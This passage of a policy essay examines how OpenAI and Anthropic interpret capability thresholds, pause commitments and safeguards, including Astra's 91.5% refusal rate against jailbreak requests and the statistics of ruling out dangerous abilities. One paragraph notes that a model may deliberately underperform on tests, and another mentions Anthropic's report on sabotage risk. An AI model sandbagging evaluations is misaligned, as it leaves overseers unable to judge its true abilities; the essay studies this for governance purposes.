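The vague description caused little trouble because people who disagree about the exact meaning of "many" could still agree that Astra qualified. Astra got a perfect score on one public test, and experts watched it find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold, even though it had a commercial reason to conclude otherwise.

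OpenAI needed much more judgement to decide what to do next. For example, it tested Astra with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A critic could object to the 8.5% it didn't refuse, and OpenAI could reply that separate monitoring systems are there to catch such failures. The framework can't settle this dispute because it doesn't specify an acceptable refusal rate or level of remaining risk. Someone who thought the safeguards inadequate could cite the same words, "sufficiently minimize", as a reason to withhold the model.

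The instruction to halt is also open to interpretation. It applies only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve them. The September announcement lists two dangers the safeguards must cover: people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions on its own. OpenAI could call this a specification, but a stricter reader might expect a detailed standard in the framework itself and could argue that work on Astra should have stopped until there was one.

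OpenAI also announced that Astra had reached the threshold on the same day it announced that the safeguards were adequate. If a halt begins only when the company finds that a model has reached the threshold, and ends when the company is satisfied with its safeguards, it can last no time at all. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions and can reject the recommendations of an internal safety group. A board committee oversees the process.

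The rule still seems to have had some effect. It gave OpenAI a reason to tighten security before it was sure about Astra, and to say publicly what it had found. It is hard to know how much of the delay the rule caused, since the Hugging Face incident had already given the company good reason to slow down.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed a model in November 2026, after dropping its commitment to pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company postponed the public release and limited employees' use of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the programs that screen for misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He added that the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

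None of the reasons Johnson reports refers to a capability threshold. The current policy commits Anthropic to keeping its screening programs at least as strong as its early ones, and this may have influenced the decision. But Amodei cited the company's view of what more capable models need, which is a judgement about the particular models. Anthropic had allowed for such judgements in April 2026, when it added to the policy a statement that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit.

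So the decision appears to have been discretionary. It was also determinate, since Anthropic withheld the model rather than release a limited version to the public. A company with good judgement may not need an exact rule to make such a decision.

The disadvantage is that people outside the company could not have predicted the delay and cannot easily check whether it should end. Because the condition is "If we are not satisfied", Anthropic can decide in January what will satisfy it. If a competitor released a better model in December, Anthropic might lower its standard in good faith. Amodei seems to recognise the general problem, and suggested that Congress could let a federal body decide when a pause in training is warranted.

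### Treating a threshold as crossed unless tests rule it out

Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both acted before they were sure a model had crossed a threshold. A company could adopt a fixed default of treating a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out. Like the Wingspread statement, this default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

The default settles many cases that would otherwise be unclear. Anthropic's biology results, for instance, supported no strong argument that the risk was low or that it was high. Under the default, the company must apply the safeguards without deciding which is true, because it clearly hasn't ruled out the danger.

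But "ruled out" has borderline cases too. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it completes a dangerous task in at least 10% of attempts. Testers let it try 20 times, and it fails every time. A model with a 10% success rate would still have about a 12% chance of failing all 20 attempts, so people would disagree about whether the testers had ruled out the threshold.

The company could make the phrase exact by requiring 95% confidence. The model would then have to fail 29 times in a row, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has just under a 5% chance of doing that. With 99% confidence, it would have to fail 44 times in a row. If testing stopped after 35 straight failures, the model would meet the first standard but not the second.

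An exact standard of this kind gives companies a reason to test their models thoroughly. A company that wants to avoid the safeguards can't just run a few weak tests and call the results unclear. The formula for marine mammals had a similar advantage, since better surveys allowed a higher limit.

However, the calculation accounts only for chance. A model may also fail because the testers don't know how to bring out its full ability, or because it deliberately underperforms. OpenAI treats any one round of tests as "a lower bound" on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. Forty-four failures with poor instructions are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve. Showing that a model has an ability may take only one success, so it is generally easier than showing that the model lacks it.

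This problem grows as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two research thresholds, but admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A cautious reviewer might have concluded that Anthropic had not ruled it out. The company partly avoided the question by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Publishing the report met some of the requirements that crossing the threshold would have triggered.

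If companies eventually can't rule out dangerous abilities in any new model, the default will apply to all of them. The rule will still be determinate, but it will no longer distinguish between models and will amount to "always use these safeguards". That may be acceptable for safeguards like Anthropic's level 3, which the company says it could adopt at reasonable cost. A rule that required companies to halt development would be much harder to accept, because it would become a permanent ban.

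The default is therefore more plausible for some responses than for others. A less burdensome precaution can need less evidence, as with the warning label and the ban on the flame retardant. OpenAI's behaviour in August roughly fits this pattern. When it couldn't rule out the Critical threshold, it tightened security and paused the work that didn't comply. A policy could specify such steps in advance, each with its own required level of confidence. It could require modest safeguards when a company can't rule out an ability, and a full halt only when the company is fairly sure that the model has it.

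Anthropic also found that acting on the default did little to persuade anyone else. It could apply safeguards to its own models because it was unsure, but "we aren't sure" was a weak argument for asking governments or competitors to do the same. A rival that got similar test results and interpreted them the same way could still adopt the opposite default and release its model.

The decision also depends on who judges whether a danger has been ruled out. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the strongest support (1.56), and most experts wanted accredited third parties to do the checking (1.28). Anthropic has given some outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. Such evaluators would face the same borderline cases, but they could choose a confidence level before testing and would have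 less reason than the developer to lower it to avoid delaying a launch.
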